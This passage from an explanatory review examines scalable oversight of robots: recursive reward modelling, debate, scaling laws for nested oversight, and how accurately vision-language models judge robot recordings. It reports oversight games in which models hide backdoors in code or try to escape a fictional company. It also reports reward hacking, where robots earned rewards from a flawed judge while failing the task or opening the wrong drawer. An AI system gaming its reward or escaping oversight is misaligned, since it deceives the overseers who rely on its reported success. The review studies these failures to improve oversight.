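Some methods aim to improve each judgement rather than apply it to more cases. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) groups existing proposals into three types: splitting a task into parts that people can check, letting a model give feedback according to human-written principles, and debate.

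**Recursive reward modelling**, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up judgement in stages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how models that have learned human preferences give feedback to other models, so that increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable systems. Suppose nobody has time to inspect every circuit board a robot repairs. People could first train a model to judge close-up pictures of single solder joints, which they can check themselves. They could then use its verdicts to judge whole boards and train a second model on those judgements. An error at the first stage would carry over to the second, where people might not notice it.

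In **debate**, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. A judge who would miss an error alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. If one model argues that a plug is fully in its socket, the other can direct the judge to the one image that shows a gap, but debate won't help if no image shows it.

### When the overseer is weaker

These methods are supposed to work even when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly success falls as the difference grows. Language models played games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model received one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and a guard with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

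$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in the game itself therefore wins one time in 11. The team then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They modelled skill at a game as flat below some minimum ability, then rising steadily, then flat again once a model plays as well as the game allows.

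They used the fitted lines to study **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 73% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success, using the best number of steps, for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

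| Game | Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the difference in ability grows. Debate looks best, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters didn't become more persuasive. In the backdoor game, by contrast, general ability helped the attackers more than the guards. The stronger attackers wrote working faults more often but didn't hide them better.

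These percentages are extrapolations from simple games in which the team instructed models to be adversaries, so they are weak evidence about a robot arm, which is not an adversary. The approach would still be useful in robotics. Researchers could plot the share of faults an overseer catches against the skill of the policy to find out whether oversight keeps up as the robot improves.

### How well models judge robots

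For robots, the most developed form of assistance is a vision-language model that rates a robot's performance from a recording. *RoboReward* tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings, using a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The best model, which the team had trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.81. Accuracy varied a lot between collections of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.4 points on one and by 1.5 on another.

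The team then used two of the models to provide the reward for a real arm and compared them with a person. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Who provided the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward's own model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A good judge can thus replace much of the human labour on simple tasks, but a mediocre one can waste most of the training.

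Specialised judges do less well on robots and settings unlike those they were trained on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) had 13 models decide whether 2,197 attempts from 14 sources had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing scores 50%. RoboReward's model scored only 62%, and most models trained to detect robot failures did worse than general-purpose ones. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of the type of robot it was trained on, but on unfamiliar robots and laboratories it was no better at separating successes from failures than the model Chen had started from.

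How well a model judges a robot's work depends more on what the model has to see than on the type of robot. In FailBench, the models were close to perfect when an object's visible movement settled the question. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, such as pushing a memory card into its slot, no model exceeded 0.60. Cropping the picture to the relevant area raised the best model's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but cropping can't reveal a contact that the camera never captured. Some of the sources had also recorded force or sound, which the test didn't use.

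Judging an attempt in progress is even harder. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that, 57.4% of the time, Google's newer robotics model correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, finds that in studies reporting the direction of error, learned judges tend to accept robots' failures as successes. In one simulation benchmark, the judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. In *OSCAR* (2026), however, GPT-5 was too strict. It agreed with people on 78 of 100 real-robot clips, accepting only 10% of failures but rejecting about a third of successes.

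The wording of an instruction can also change a model's verdict. The review describes a test in which GPT-5.1 judged each recording under several phrasings of the same instruction. When the rewording changed the perspective on the action and its goal, the model rated 30% of recordings as a failure under one phrasing and a success under another. Specialised robot models were much more consistent.

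### Does a shrinking share matter?

People will very likely watch a smaller share of robots' behaviour as the number of robots grows. A reviewer who takes four seconds to compare two 1.5-second clips can cover six hours of robot movement in an eight-hour shift. That is 75% of what one robot does in that time, but 0.75% of what 100 robots do.

Checking a small share of episodes can still be enough to measure a common fault. If every robot in a fleet runs the same frozen policy, 3,000 randomly chosen episodes without a failure show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, regardless of how many episodes nobody checked. But sampling is not enough when every failure has to be stopped, because it can't prevent failures outside the sample. A fleet that completes 100,000 episodes a day and fails once in 1,000 has 100 failures a day, and the reviewer sees hardly any of them.

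Cost is also less of a barrier than it seems, because one judgement can guide many actions. For the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. They concluded that further reducing the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns. Judging an hour-long cleaning job would cost more than judging a two-second clip.

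A shrinking share doesn't by itself show that people need new methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems that do AI research, defines the **oversight gap** as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Scalable oversight aims to increase how much people can supervise, but people can also reduce the supervision robots need by slowing them down, freezing their policies or keeping them away from fragile objects. Those measures may close the gap for an arm behind a fence, but probably not for thousands of robots in homes, since homes are full of fragile objects and their owners want the robots to be quick.

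### Judging late without harm

The claim that judgement must come before harm is weaker when no harm is possible. Amodei and colleagues use the term **bounded exploration** for letting a robot explore freely within safe limits. A small drone flying high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another controller has time to rescue it. If an arm has a strict force limit and handles only wooden blocks, a person can judge its attempts an hour later. HIL-SERL used a similar approach for the whip task, which was too quick for live correction.

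Defenders of scalable oversight can reply that somebody has to know what the limits must prevent before setting them. Amodei and colleagues accept that fixed rules work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they expect such cases to become rarer as robots do more complicated work.

There is some evidence that software can reliably check for a hazard once somebody has specified it. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety checks with human reviewers on 240 recordings of simulated robots. The checks flagged 98.8% of the recordings that reviewers considered unsafe, and reviewers agreed with 95.8% of the flags. The hazard was specified in advance for both, so the result doesn't show that either would notice an unexpected one. The reviewers were also an imperfect standard, because brief contacts are hard to see on video.

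Late judgement also gives a robot that is still learning more time to practise bad habits. If a person takes an hour to notice that the robot has been earning rewards for one, someone has to roll back the training, even if nothing has broken.

### What is easy to check

Robots also differ from the systems that most worry researchers in this field, because physical results are often easy to check. After a robot installs a memory card, switching on the computer shows whether it detects the card. A scale shows whether a robot has poured the right amount of water. Such tests take little effort and don't depend on how capable the robot is, so a policy can become far more skilled than its overseer without becoming harder to judge.

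This is a strong objection for tasks with a clear finish, and I would expect it to cover much of factory work.

Checking the result is weaker when the damage doesn't show in it. A computer may detect the memory card even though the robot has cracked the edge of the motherboard, and an office can look clean with a phone in the rubbish. It also can't prevent harm that happens quickly, because a glass that falls in the middle of a task is already broken when anyone inspects the table.

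### No milliseconds saved

Most of these methods improve judgement after the event, which doesn't help an overseer who has 0.35 seconds to stop an arm. A comparison takes three to five seconds once the clips have finished. In the debates that Engels and colleagues ran, the judge decided after three rounds of argument. In *OSCAR*, GPT-5 received 32 images from a complete recording.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 can process live video, and Hansen and Xu report that it halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near. But its estimates of when an event occurred in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

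The best reply is that slow judgements can train fast software. The Blocker in HIRL worked at full speed after learning from people who watched slowed-down games. Better judgements could similarly produce better safety filters and policies that reach dangerous situations less often. This helps, but people have to make the judgements before an emergency, and the training covers only dangers similar to those they have judged.

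Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also have to treat noticing a problem and stopping the model as separate tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would be far too slow for a robot arm, but it may be fast enough for many problems in a training run that lasts weeks. The 35 seconds do not include the time a person or a monitor takes to notice that something is wrong.

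### Who checks the judge?

An AI judge makes mistakes, so people have to check it too, but checking a judge can take much less work than doing its job. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge is as accurate as GPT-5 was in *OSCAR*. It would reject about 90 of the failures and 306 of the successes. A person who reviewed only the rejected attempts would watch 396 recordings instead of 1,000 and find 90% of the failures.

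The judge's mistakes matter more when the robot trains on the judge's verdicts, because training favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a simulated robot training to assemble a nut earned rising rewards from a vision-language model but never completed the task.

Less extreme errors can also do damage. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used progress scores to decide how strongly a real robot should copy each recorded action. Scores from a general-purpose model lowered the robot's success at opening a drawer from 46.7% to 18.3%, while scores from a specialised model raised it to 61.7%. When the task was pulling a tissue from a box, the general-purpose model's scores raised success from 8.3% to 95%, slightly more than the specialised model's did. It would have been hard to predict the drawer failure from the tissue result.

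Combining judges helps only a little. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. A force sensor would probably help more than a third model given the same pictures.

A more promising approach is to look for the judge's weaknesses before training. In *CriticHack*, where robots learned to open the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues checked which failures scored well above the attempts they could replace. This correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they tried it. They also repaired the reward by scoring each attempt again on computer-generated images in which every object that the instruction doesn't name is back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures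 were 10.8% with the repaired reward and 24.2% with the original, while success was about the same. However, the repair requires a simulation of the scene and someone who knows which kind of mistake to look for.

Checking the judge once isn't enough if the robot keeps learning, since a new policy may produce failures that the judge has never seen. So people need to keep reviewing new random samples of the attempts the judge accepts. If they find no failures in a sample of 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the judge's acceptances are wrong. The sample can be the same size for ten robots as for 1,000 if they share a policy.
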